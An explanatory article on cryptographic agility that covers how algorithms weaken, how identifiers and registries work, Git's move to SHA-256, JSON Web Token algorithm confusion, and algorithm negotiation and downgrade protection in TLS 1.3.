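# Cryptographic agility: designing systems so that broken algorithms can be replaced

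## What cryptographic agility is and why algorithms have to be replaced

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in protocols, software and hardware while the system stays secure and keeps running. A cryptographic algorithm, sometimes called a primitive, is a basic procedure, usually public, for scrambling, signing or checking data. A handful of algorithms protect most of the world's banking, messaging and web traffic. Attacks on them improve over time, so each will probably have to be replaced at some point. Removing an old algorithm from a working system is slow and expensive, and the study of agility covers the design choices and planning that make it faster and cheaper.

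### The algorithms and the protocol around them

Cryptographic systems rely mainly on four kinds of algorithm. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and anyone with the same key can unscramble it. The usual cipher today is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A hash function condenses an input of any length into a short value that serves as its fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A signature scheme gives its user a private key for signing and a public key that anyone else can use to check the signature. Key establishment lets two computers agree on a secret key even if others are listening to their exchange.

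A protocol is the set of rules by which computers combine these methods. Transport Layer Security (TLS), for example, protects the connection between a web browser and a bank. The browser and the bank's server use key establishment to obtain a shared secret, and the server signs part of the exchange so that the browser can tell it from an impostor. A hash function helps turn the shared secret into working keys. A cipher then encrypts the pages, and a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag on each piece of data, lets the receiver detect tampering. Engineers call the algorithms chosen for a connection a cipher suite.

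### How an algorithm weakens while its text stays the same

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits. A strength of n bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^n operations, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. A suite of algorithms is at most as strong as its weakest part. For example, if a message is encrypted with a 128-bit AES key, and that key is encrypted with a 256-bit key, the message has at most 128 bits of protection (Housley, 2015, *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*).

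The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government published in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible keys. A machine that tests 10^9 keys a second needs 7.2 × 10^7 seconds, about two years and three months, to try them all, and on average it finds the right key in half that time. At 10^12 keys a second, the whole search takes 20 hours. Faster hardware alone accounts for the difference. Even at the faster rate, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^19 years, because a thousandfold gain in speed offsets only about ten bits of key length.

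A better attack can weaken an algorithm far more than faster hardware can, because it lowers the exponent in the number of attempts needed. The hash function SHA-1 has a 160-bit output, so its designers could expect an attacker to need about 2^80 attempts to find two inputs with the same output (80 and not 160, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs). In 2005 researchers found a way to do it with fewer. Progress in factoring and in computing power had a similar effect on RSA, a public-key algorithm whose safety depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the US standards agency NIST required numbers of at least 1,024 bits in 2000, for a strength of 80 bits, and 2,048 bits from 2013, for a strength of 112 bits.

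A single new attack can greatly reduce the work needed to break an algorithm. This happened to HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for further signature schemes that resist quantum computers. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, by the AI company Anthropic, described an attack that the company's model had found. The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key of HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38. At 10^9 operations a second, that reduces the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they also lost about half their effective key size.

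A security strength figure is therefore based on the best attack published so far. For this reason, designers should follow Housley's advice and assume that faster computers or better attacks will eventually make any algorithm obsolete.

### Three definitions

Housley's memo is RFC 7696, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's protocol standards. The term is older. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (2026), a paper by researchers at several German institutes, traces early use to RFC 6421, which dealt with RADIUS, a protocol that networks use to check who may log in. The same paper says that no unified definition exists and adopts one by Näther and colleagues. Barker and colleagues wrote their definition for NIST in a December 2025 white paper, CSWP 39. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*,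 a guide to migration, repeated it word for word on 5 November 2026 and listed no newer edition of the white paper.

| Definition | What people must be able to change | What must hold meanwhile | Found only here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housley, 2015 | The algorithm suite of a protocol | No condition stated | The change is easy, and the new suite is "more desirable" |
| Barker and colleagues, 2025 | Algorithms in protocols, applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructures | Security and ongoing operations | Hardware and firmware count; security must survive the change |
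| Näther and colleagues | Encryption methods and keying material | Business continuity | Users can identify what is in use; keys count too |

A protocol that moves smoothly to a new algorithm suite is agile by Housley's standard, even if half the devices that use it contain chips that cannot support the new suite. Under NIST's wording, those chips make the system less agile. Näther and colleagues add the ability to identify methods, which the other two definitions omit, so a company that cannot find its algorithms is not agile, however modular its software. But their term "encryption methods", read literally, excludes signatures and hash functions, and a firm that replaced a strong cipher with a weak one without downtime would still meet their condition of preserving business continuity.

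Barker and colleagues accept that the exact meaning of cryptographic agility depends on the setting, and they define it for three. An agile computing system can adopt new algorithms and stop using vulnerable ones without interrupting its operation. An agile protocol lets the parties keep communicating throughout the change. An agile enterprise can make the change quickly and leave its infrastructure largely as it was.

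### Neighbouring activities

A migration is a single change from an old algorithm to a new one. A company can complete it by rewriting every program with the new algorithm fixed in the code, but it will then have to do the same work next time. Agility reduces the work needed for the next change.

Changing keys is different from changing algorithms. Administrators replace keys routinely because a key may leak or has been in use too long, but a new DES key still has 56 bits and can be found by the same search. Barker and colleagues point out that each key goes with a particular algorithm, so letting keys expire, or revoking them, is a useful way to retire the algorithm. Moving to longer keys is a borderline case. Going from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit RSA keeps the same algorithm, but a device built for one fixed key size cannot make the change, and its owner has to replace the device much as if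 the algorithm were new.

The third related practice is repair. Programmers can implement a sound algorithm badly, in which case they need to correct the code but can keep the algorithm. Anthropic distinguishes such errors, which its model had earlier found in several cryptographic libraries, from flaws in the mathematics. NIST separates repair from algorithm replacement less sharply. Barker and colleagues include replacing one implementation with another among the transitions that an organisation should plan for. That is reasonable, since the same modular design serves both purposes, but patching a system promptly doesn't show that its owner could change the algorithm.

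### Two cases that test the definition

NIST's definitions of cryptographic agility include stopping the use of vulnerable algorithms. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, defines agility as a property that "permits changing or upgrading" algorithms or parameters. Suppose the makers of a mail server can add any algorithm by an update but can never remove one, because some customer may still depend on it. The server plausibly meets ETSI's definition but not NIST's. NIST's is the better test because, as long as the server accepts an old algorithm, an attacker who can steer a connection towards it only has to break that algorithm, whatever else the server supports.

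Housley notes that software must keep supporting old algorithms to read stored mailbox messages that were encrypted with them. Retiring an algorithm therefore means no longer using it to protect new data, though software may need to keep the ability to read old data for years.

A protocol can also use a sound algorithm in a flawed way. TLS originally computed the authentication tag first, then added padding and encrypted everything, an order known as MAC-then-encrypt. The receiver therefore had to decrypt data before it could check whether anyone had altered them, and its reactions to altered data could reveal something about the contents. Switching to another cipher of the same type doesn't fix this weakness, because the order of operations stays the same. The IETF specified a way to encrypt first and compute the tag afterwards, and Housley expected later versions of TLS to allow only authenticated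 encryption, in which a single algorithm does both jobs and the protocol no longer has to set their order. That solution included new algorithms, but making them compulsory required a change to the protocol's rules.

Housley writes that in most cases the algorithm remains strong and the attack exploits how a particular protocol uses it. If he is right, the ability to swap algorithms addresses the less common kind of failure, and a protocol also needs a way to move to a new version. Swapping under pressure can also do harm. After the BEAST attack on TLS, many sites turned off modern algorithms in favour of older, clearly weaker ones.

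### How much warning to expect

Housley wrote in 2015 that algorithms rarely fail without warning, and the NIST white paper repeats the sentence almost word for word. Housley co-wrote the white paper, so it isn't independent support for the claim, but the history that both documents cite does support it. Block ciphers moved from DES to Triple DES (which applies DES several times with different keys) and then to AES over decades. The first serious sign of weakness in SHA-1 appeared in 2005, and NIST now recommends that nobody use it after 2030.

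That history concerns algorithms that many experts had studied for years. Newer schemes have had less scrutiny and may fail with little warning. Anthropic cites SIKE, another candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, which researchers found they could break completely in an hour on a laptop. HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review when Anthropic's model found its attack. The work took about 60 hours, cost about $100,000, and was supervised by a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of mathematics. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and the public on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme a day later, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Neither failure harmed users, because NIST runs such competitions to find weak candidates before anyone relies on them.

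The same research suggests the opposite for AES. The model sped up the best attack on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, or 7 to 10 bits, and the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. The improvement was much larger for LEA, a less-studied cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though Anthropic had not finished analysing it. None of these attacks works against the full ciphers in use, but they suggest that the years of notice Housley had in mind are a safer expectation for AES than for the many lesser-known ciphers in small devices.

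A larger alarm came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on hard lattice problems. One of the papers contains a method by which a quantum computer could solve some of these problems faster than before, though Anthropic stressed that this applies only at sizes far beyond those in use, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long, or roughly 2^1000, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel also thought it reasonable to expect improvements, and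 Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in the structured kind of lattice behind both standards had fallen. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a weaker hardness assumption does not necessarily mean a broken standard.

On its own, the episode fits the old pattern, in which a public sign of weakness appears long before any practical danger. It also strengthens the case for agility over migration alone, because it cast doubt on the algorithms to which organisations are now moving. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that the review group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to continue migrating and to build systems that can change algorithms quickly.

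Two days later, the US government's statements were less clear. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said jointly that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. A separate NSA advisory described a "significant threat" and discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". That phrase, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, does not identify the systems. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the commentator thezvi, attributes the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is correct, governments and large vendors received some of the warning before everyone else. The November edition of NIST's guide did not include the question "Can AI break encryption?", but NIST had added it by 3 December. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*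 found no practical break of RSA at that point.

A large quantum computer would break RSA and the other older public-key algorithms. Warnings of one have been public for years but give no date, and NIST's guide cites estimates from 2030 to more than thirty years away. The notice needed depends on the data. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack exists, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA believes adversaries already do so. According to Housley, SHA-1's successor took more than five years to go from specification to widespread use. If migrating to a new encryption algorithm takes that long and the data must stay secret for ten years, its owner needs about fifteen years' notice of a break. For a signature that a browser checks once, when it connects, the notice only has to cover the migration.

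## Algorithm identifiers and registries

A computer that receives an encrypted message cannot tell from the bytes which cipher produced them, so Housley requires every IETF protocol that uses cryptography to have a way to identify the algorithm or suite in use. He regards an identifier as only a minimal step towards agility, because people still have to write, install and configure software for the new algorithm.

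### Where the identifier goes

A protocol can carry the identifier in a field of the message. To change algorithms, a standards body assigns a new value, programmers add code for it, and senders start writing the new value in the field. The message format stays the same, and the old and new algorithms can run side by side during the change. The field adds a few bytes to the message and requires some code to read it. It also creates a new risk, because anyone who can alter the field may be able to influence how the receiver treats the message.

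A system can also store the identifier in a key table, which lists each key with its algorithm. Messages then don't need an algorithm field that an outsider could tamper with. However, administrators have to make matching entries at both ends, and if one end switches algorithms early, the other applies the wrong one and rejects the messages it receives. This is manageable for two routers owned by the same company, but not for a public web server, which can't arrange table entries in advance with millions of strangers.

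Without either of these, the protocol's version number has to identify the algorithms. This is simple to run, since administrators have nothing to choose. But replacing one algorithm requires a new version of the whole protocol. Barker and colleagues note that changing a version number usually takes significant effort from the standards body, and programmers and operators can start their work only after that.

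Real protocols mix these methods. In TLS 1.2, the version number determines the default method for deriving keys, and a cipher suite identifier specifies the other algorithms.

### One identifier per algorithm or one per suite

Suppose a protocol supports 5 key exchanges, 4 signature schemes, 6 ciphers and 3 hash functions. If each algorithm has its own identifier, the protocol needs 5 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 18 identifiers. If each identifier stands for a complete suite, it could need up to 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360, though designers would register only the useful combinations. Adding a seventh cipher takes one new identifier under the first design and up to 60 under the second. To retire a cipher, an administrator would likewise switch off one entry under the first design and up to 60 under the second.

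An advantage of suite identifiers is that whoever defines a suite has to fill every position and can check that the parts work together, so two computers that agree on a suite have also agreed on which algorithms to combine. With 18 separate identifiers, the same 360 combinations are possible, and each program has to decide during the connection which ones to accept. For instance, it might have to refuse a strong cipher paired with a weak key exchange. Housley considers both designs sound and asks only that designers choose one and use it consistently. Under either design, protocols have traditionally kept a cipher and its mode of operation (the rule for applying it to long messages) together because some ciphers and modes are incompatible.

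TLS 1.2 uses cipher suites, each of which identifies a combination of algorithms. In TLS_DHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256, for example, DHE is a form of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, RSA is the signature scheme, AES with a 128-bit key in GCM mode is the cipher, and SHA-256 is the hash function.

TLS 1.3 kept the term "cipher suite" but reduced what a suite covers. TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 specifies only the cipher and the hash function, and the browser lists its key exchanges and signature schemes separately. Suite identifiers therefore cover only part of the negotiation, although Barker and colleagues describe TLS 1.3 as a protocol that negotiates with them.

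IKEv2 sets up keys for IPsec, which protects traffic between networks. It most commonly uses a separate identifier for each algorithm, and it also carries the identifiers for the two other IPsec protocols, which protect the data.

| Protocol | What one identifier covers | Identifiers needed in the example | Added for a seventh cipher | Added for a sixth key exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | A whole suite | Up to 360 | Up to 60 | Up to 72 |
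| TLS 1.3 | A cipher with a hash function, or one key exchange, or one signature scheme | Up to 27 | Up to 3 | 1 |
| IKEv2 | Usually one algorithm | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters most for the move to post-quantum algorithms, which replaces key exchanges and signatures but leaves ciphers such as AES in place. Under the TLS 1.3 design, a new key exchange needs one new value and works with every existing cipher. This is safe only if the designers have checked that every combination is acceptable.

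### When the identifier leaves something out

The TLS 1.2 suite above specifies a 128-bit AES key but no length for the Diffie-Hellman key. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side does arithmetic with a very large prime number, whose length largely determines how hard the exchange is to break. A server could use a 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit prime under the same identifier.

Leaving the length of the prime out of the suite identifier made it easy to introduce longer keys, since nobody had to define a new suite. It also caused connections to fail. A server that uses a 2,048-bit prime and an old client that can handle only 1,024 bits can agree on a suite, but the client then receives the prime and rejects it as too long. Short primes are a worse problem for security, because a client that checks only the suite identifier will accept a prime that is much too short.

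In 2015 Housley wrote that including the key length in an algorithm identifier makes it harder to move to longer keys but easier to move away from short ones. Barker and colleagues, in a NIST white paper that Housley co-wrote, write that leaving the length open makes it easier to move away from short keys. Both claims can be true because moving away from short keys involves both starting to use long keys and ceasing to accept short ones. An open length makes it easier to start using long keys, because an administrator only has to change a setting, but harder to stop accepting short ones, because they have no separate identifier to switch off. Instead, every program needs its own rule about the shortest key it will accept, and the other side can't see that rule until the connection fails. Both documents recommend that the parties negotiate anything the identifier leaves open, including key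 sizes.

### Registries

An identifier is useful only if programmers working independently give it the same meaning. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) therefore keeps public registries that match each value to an algorithm. Housley recommends a registry for every IETF protocol that uses such identifiers. He also recommends that nobody remove or change an entry, except to mark it as deprecated when people should no longer implement the algorithm.

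Housley's rule implicitly excludes reuse, since giving an old value to a new algorithm would change the entry. If IANA reassigned the number of an abandoned cipher, a router that hadn't been updated for ten years would still connect the number with the old cipher. It would advertise support for the number to its peers, and then the connection would fail or the router would produce garbage. A program opening an old archive would apply the new cipher to data encrypted with the old one. Keeping dead entries uses little of the available space. TLS suite identifiers are two bytes long, which allows 65,536 values, about 180 times the 360 suites in the example.

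A deprecation mark in a registry is advice to programmers and doesn't disable the algorithm in software already in use. It is also separate from NIST's decisions about which algorithms US agencies may use. Housley wants registries to mark unused algorithms as well as weak ones, because code that rarely runs can hide bugs for years.

### Git: names without a label

Git, which programmers use to record the history of their code, names every file, directory and revision with the hash of its contents. From the start in 2005 the hash function was SHA-1, and each name was a string of 40 hexadecimal digits with no identifier for the function. Git's developers are now dealing with the consequences of that omission. Each revision also contains the name of the one before it, so the latest name can be used to verify the whole history behind it, as Chacon (2026) explains in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256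 default will be a costly mistake*. Revisions and directories contain the names of other objects (Git's word for files, directories and revisions), so a new hash function changes their contents as well as their names, while for files it changes only the names.

In February 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git's developers adopted a hardened version of SHA-1 that resists this particular attack, and in late 2018 they chose SHA-256 as SHA-1's successor.

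Under the Git project's transition plan, a setting in each repository, the store that holds a project's history, records that it uses SHA-256, and individual object names carry no label. All but the earliest versions of Git stop with an error if they don't recognise the setting, so they can't misread the data.

A further setting adds compatibility with SHA-1. Git then keeps a table on the user's computer that matches every old name to its new one. When the user fetches work from a server that still uses SHA-1, Git:

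- computes the SHA-1 name of each object it receives
- sorts the objects so that each one comes after those it refers to
- replaces any SHA-1 names inside each object with SHA-256 names from the table
- computes the object's own SHA-256 name and adds the pair to the table.

When the user sends work back, Git makes the substitution in reverse, so the server doesn't need to support SHA-256. The plan also describes four modes for the names that people type and read. In the first, users see only SHA-1 names while Git stores SHA-256. In the second and third, they can type either kind, and Git displays SHA-1 names in the second and SHA-256 names in the third. In the fourth, they use only SHA-256 names.

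Git's developers rejected switching each project on a single day because, for a project as large as the Linux kernel, every developer, server operator and supporting tool would have had to change at once. They also decided against letting new revisions refer to old ones by their SHA-1 names, because old hash functions would have accumulated forever and nobody could have trusted the older history without further work. If Git names had included an algorithm label from the start, software could have easily told old names from new ones, but this second decision means the developers would still have needed to convert the history.

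When a developer signs a Git revision, the signed text contains names but does not say which hash function produced them. Their length currently identifies the function, because SHA-256 names have 64 digits and SHA-1 names have 40. If Git ever adopts another function with a 40-digit or 64-digit output, its developers will have to change the format of signed text.

Git has been able to run a repository entirely on SHA-256 since version 2.29, released in October 2020, according to *Git and SHA-256* (2020). Six years later, SHA-1 is still the default. Git's list of breaking changes says that version 3.0 will use SHA-256 for new repositories. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), contributors agreed to release version 2.98 in December 2026, then 2.99 and 3.0 together in spring 2027. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive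 clones* (2026) reports that the newest release in November was 2.56.1. One of the biggest obstacles was the lack of support on websites where developers share code. By September, GitLab had supported SHA-256 for about a year, while GitHub had only announced a private beta.

Existing repositories will keep SHA-1, and users can still choose it for new ones. In an undated message to Git's mailing list, the developer brian m. carlson wrote that the code for using both hash functions together worked, except with submodules and with clones that copy only part of a repository. At that point carlson had not submitted the code to the main project.

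Chacon thinks the change will cost a great deal and achieve almost nothing. To exploit a collision, an attacker has to create both files, win a project's trust with the harmless one, and swap in the malicious one later. He estimates that producing a collision costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, and says nobody has demonstrated a practical way to exploit one. He accepts that a signature on the harmless file would appear to cover the malicious one. The developers want to change mainly because a future attack on SHA-1 may have no workaround like the hardened version. Chacon may be right about today's danger, but the change will have taken about ten years from the first collision to a new default, so waiting for a practical attack would leave projects exposed for years.

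### JSON Web Tokens: a label that the attacker writes

A JSON Web Token is a short piece of signed text that a server gives a user as proof of a claim, such as that the user has logged in as an administrator. It has a header, a payload containing the claim, and a signature. The "alg" field in the header identifies the signature algorithm. *jwt algorithm confusion* (McLean, March 2015) showed that many libraries relied on this field in a way that let anyone forge tokens.

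A token's signature covers its header, so the server can't trust the header until it has checked the signature. But a library that uses "alg" has to read the header to find out how to check the signature, which lets whoever sends the token choose the method.

The simplest forgery used an algorithm called "none", which the standard included for tokens whose integrity someone had already verified. "None" was one of two algorithms that every implementation had to support. An attacker wrote "none" in the header, put any claim in the payload, and left the signature empty. Some libraries then reported the signature as valid.

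The other forgery exploited the difference between RSA and HMAC. The key that checks an RSA signature is public, whereas HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, uses the same secret key to create and check the code. Many libraries had a single function for checking tokens, which took a token and a key, and a server that used RSA passed in its public key. An attacker could write HMAC in the header of a false token and compute its code using the server's public key as the secret. The library followed the header, computed the same code from the same key and accepted the token. The attacker needed an exact copy of the key text, including its line breaks, but could get one because the key was public.

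McLean had warned a library maintainer privately on 9 March, in a message reproduced in *04 01 15 Transparency* (2015). In *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* (2015), an article for the company Auth0, he told users of five libraries to update if they used public-key algorithms. Spilman reported the flaws to a security mailing list on 31 March in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)* (2015). The copy of his notice archived by Openwall (2015) links to fixes for node-jsonwebtoken and pyjwt but has question marks beside php-jwt and jsjwt.

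By then, most libraries had begun to reject "none" whenever the server supplied a key. McLean considered this insufficient because the attacker still controlled the choice of algorithm. He proposed that the server specify the algorithm when it calls the checking function, since it already knows which one it uses. A server that needs several algorithms would have a separate key for each and use the token's key ID field to find the right one. The library would ignore "alg", or at most confirm that it matches the algorithm the server specified. McLean also wanted the standard to deprecate "alg".

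His proposal in effect moves the algorithm identifier from the message to a key table. An attacker can still write any key ID, but each ID selects only a key and algorithm that the server's owner has already paired. The owner can still change algorithms easily by adding a new key with a new algorithm, signing new tokens with it, and deleting the old key when the last old token has expired.

### Stored data

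For a live connection, an identifier only has to keep its meaning until the connection ends. Both computers are online, so they can agree on an algorithm they both support, and a server's owner can drop an old algorithm once enough visitors support a newer one. Tokens last a little longer, but they expire. A file or an archived email may have to stay readable for decades, and its author may no longer be around to encrypt it again. The file or a record kept with it therefore has to include the identifier, and the registry has to keep the entry for as long as any copy exists.

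Software should have separate settings for protecting new data and for reading old data. If a weak cipher has only one on/off switch, the owner must either lose access to old data or keep using the cipher for new data.

Keeping the old code is also risky, because rarely used code can contain undetected bugs, as Housley warns. He advises programmers to measure which algorithms people use and remove the others in future releases. Measurements of network connections would miss an archive that someone opens once a year, so programmers need to check stored files before they remove an algorithm. Converting the files to a new algorithm would let them delete the old code, but they would have to process the whole archive.

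Signatures need earlier action than encrypted files. If a cipher breaks, the owner can still decrypt old files, though an attacker may be able to read them too. If a signature scheme or its hash function breaks, an old signature may no longer prove anything, because an attacker could have forged it recently. The owner therefore has to add a stronger signature while the old one is still trustworthy. Git's transition plan lets developers sign new revisions under both SHA-1 and SHA-256, in separate fields, and older versions of Git can still check the SHA-1 signature. The plan explicitly does not try to strengthen existing signatures, so those will remain only as reliable as SHA-1.

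## How two parties agree on an algorithm

Two computers that are online at the same time can negotiate, meaning they choose an algorithm together, whereas the reader of an old file has to use whatever algorithm its author chose. Usually one computer lists the algorithms it supports and the other picks one. This allows a gradual change, because updated computers can use a new algorithm with each other straight away and still connect to older computers.

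### The handshake in TLS 1.3

Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current rules, a minor update that the IETF published in July. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, a few messages in which the computers settle on algorithms and keys. The computer that opens the connection, such as one running a web browser, is the client. Its first message, the ClientHello, contains:

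- the versions of TLS that the client supports
- its cipher suites
- its key-exchange methods, which the standard calls groups
- the signature algorithms that it can check
- a key share, which is the client's half of a key exchange, for one or more of the groups.

The client orders each list by preference. It has to guess which group to use for its key share, because it computes the share before it knows which groups the server supports.

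The server chooses a cipher suite, a group and a signature algorithm independently. If the client and server have no group or suite in common, the server must end the connection. Otherwise it replies with a ServerHello containing the chosen version, suite and group and the server's key share. Both sides can now calculate the same secret, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake with keys derived from it. The server sends its certificate (which links its public key to its name), a signature and a Finished message. The client checks all three and sends its own Finished message.

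Suppose a client supports both an old group, X25519 (a form of Diffie-Hellman), and a new one, X25519MLKEM768 (a hybrid of X25519 and the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM). The hybrid's key share is 1,216 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519. An old server supports only X25519, while a new server supports both groups and prefers the hybrid.

| Key shares in the first message | Old server | New server |
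|---|---|---|
| Both groups | Ignores the hybrid and uses X25519 | Uses the hybrid |
| X25519 only | Uses X25519 | Asks for a retry, then uses the hybrid |
| Hybrid only | Asks for a retry, then uses X25519 | Uses the hybrid |

In every row the client lists both groups, so the result is the same and only the number of messages differs. If the server chooses a group that the client listed but sent no share for, it requests a retry and names the group. The client must check that it offered the group and had not already sent a share for it, then send its ClientHello again with a single key share for that group. If the server requests a second retry, the client ends the connection.

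A retry adds a round trip between client and server. According to the security company Red Sift, modern clients avoid this by sending shares for both groups. A new server that receives only an X25519 share can also accept it without a retry and list all its groups in the encrypted part of the handshake, so the client can choose a better share next time. The client may use that list only after the handshake succeeds.

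In January 2025, only 0.8% of the origin servers behind Cloudflare preferred post-quantum groups, according to *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for Post-Quantum Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025). Origin servers are the machines that host the websites, and Cloudflare relays traffic for about a fifth of all websites.

### Protecting the choice from tampering

The ClientHello is not encrypted, so anyone who controls part of the network can change it. The server has to act on the message before it can tell whether it is genuine, as a library does when it reads the "alg" field of a JSON Web Token. Without protection, an attacker could carry out a downgrade attack by deleting the strong options, forcing both computers onto the weakest algorithm they still accept.

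TLS 1.3 checks the whole exchange at the end. Each computer keeps a running hash of all the handshake messages it has sent and received. The server signs this hash with the private key that matches its certificate. The server then sends a Finished message, which is a MAC over the same messages plus the signature, made with a key derived from the shared secret. The client sends its own Finished message to the server for the same purpose.

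Suppose an attacker removes the hybrid group and its key share from the ClientHello. The new server then picks X25519, the only group left. The client can't detect the attack from this choice, because an old server would have picked the same group. But the server signs a hash that covers the shortened message, and the client computes its hash from the message it sent. The signature therefore fails the client's check, and the client has to end the connection. Interfering with a retry doesn't help the attacker, because the hash also covers the first ClientHello and the server's retry request.

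A separate check covers the choice of version. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but has agreed to use TLS 1.2 must end the random number in its ServerHello with the letters "DOWNGRD" followed by a byte with the value 1. A client that supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it finds these eight bytes, since they mean both computers could have used the newer version. An attacker can't normally remove them, because a TLS 1.2 server signs its random number. The exception is static RSA, an old key exchange in which the server doesn't sign that number.

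All of these checks depend on cryptographic algorithms, which may themselves weaken. Suppose a server has an RSA certificate and an attacker with a quantum computer has worked out the server's private key. The attacker can delete the hybrid group from the ClientHello, complete an X25519 exchange with the client, and sign the altered messages as the server. The client accepts the signature, so offering the hybrid group has not protected it.

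However, this attacker has to be present during the connection. Someone who records traffic today and breaks RSA in fifteen years can't go back and change the list. A post-quantum key exchange therefore protects traffic recorded today from later decryption, even if the server still signs with RSA. This is probably why Ahmad calls the move to post-quantum signatures less urgent, though much harder, than the move to new key exchanges.

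An attacker who could produce two sets of handshake messages with the same hash might get the server to sign one and show the client the other, so Rescorla forbids both MD5, an older hash function, and SHA-1 in handshake signatures. TLS 1.3 also lengthens the MAC in the Finished message from 12 bytes to the length of the hash output, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256.

Housley warns that if a protocol allows only one algorithm for protecting the negotiation, that algorithm will eventually prove weak. Barker and colleagues add that the protection should be at least as strong as any suite the parties may negotiate in future, which could mean making several algorithms mandatory. Because a TLS 1.3 cipher suite includes the hash function, the IETF can introduce a stronger hash without changing the protocol, though people still have to disable the weak one.

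### Algorithms that every implementation must support

A browser that supports only X25519 cannot connect to a server that supports only P-256, an older elliptic-curve group. Standards bodies prevent this by choosing mandatory-to-implement algorithms, which every product has to support. An administrator can still prefer another algorithm, or turn the mandatory one off and accept that some visitors may be unable to connect.

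The mandatory list for TLS 1.3 consists of one cipher suite (128-bit AES in GCM mode with SHA-256), P-256 for key exchange, and specified forms of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Another standard can set a different list for a particular application. Rescorla recommends X25519 but doesn't require it, although Red Sift reports that historically all TLS 1.3 servers supported it and clients could safely guess it. The mandatory list doesn't include a post-quantum group, so a client that offered only post-quantum groups would fail to connect to a server that supports only the mandatory algorithms.

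Housley wants each protocol to have a small set of mandatory algorithms and the IETF to replace them before they become dangerously weak. He recommends listing them in a companion document that the base specification refers to. The IETF can then change the list without revising the base specification, and the protocol can advance through the IETF's stages of maturity even if the list changes often. TLS 1.3 instead puts its mandatory list in the main specification. New algorithms can still get identifiers through the registries, but making one mandatory means amending that specification.

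Some protocols leave the choice of mandatory algorithms to the standards that use them. The Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a format for signed and encrypted data, has no mandatory algorithms. S/MIME, a standard for secure email that uses CMS, sets its own, and other users of the format can choose differently. A new algorithm can become mandatory in two steps, as AES did in S/MIME. According to Barker and colleagues, version 3.1 introduced support for AES in 2004 and version 3.2 made it mandatory in 2010, which gave programmers six years to add it.

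Programmers can plan better if they know what will become mandatory. IETF standards use the word MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a strong recommendation and MAY for an option. A 2005 standard for IKEv2 algorithms added three labels, which Housley defines with slight changes:

- SHOULD+ means SHOULD now, and the algorithm will probably become a MUST.
- SHOULD- means SHOULD now, and the algorithm will probably fall to MAY or lower.
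- MUST- means MUST now, but the IETF expects to downgrade the algorithm, probably no further than SHOULD or SHOULD- at first.

For example, the maker of a router that will stay in use for ten years could include a SHOULD+ algorithm before any customer asks for it, and avoid making the router depend on a MUST- algorithm. The labels do not give dates, so the maker still has to estimate when the requirements will change.

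### Finding out who supports a new algorithm

Before turning off an old algorithm, an operator needs to know how many of the other parties can use the new one. A TLS server can measure this for its visitors by counting the options in each ClientHello. Measuring it for servers is harder because somebody has to connect to and test them. In January 2025, Ahmad reported that more than 30% of connections from visitors to Cloudflare used the hybrid group, while the company had to scan the servers behind it to find out what they supported.

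Email needs another method, since the recipient may be offline when the sender encrypts a message. S/MIME programs can share an attribute called SMIMECapabilities, which lists the algorithms they support in order of preference. A sender can safely use a new cipher once every recipient has listed it. One recipient with an old program prevents this for the whole group unless the sender encrypts separate copies.

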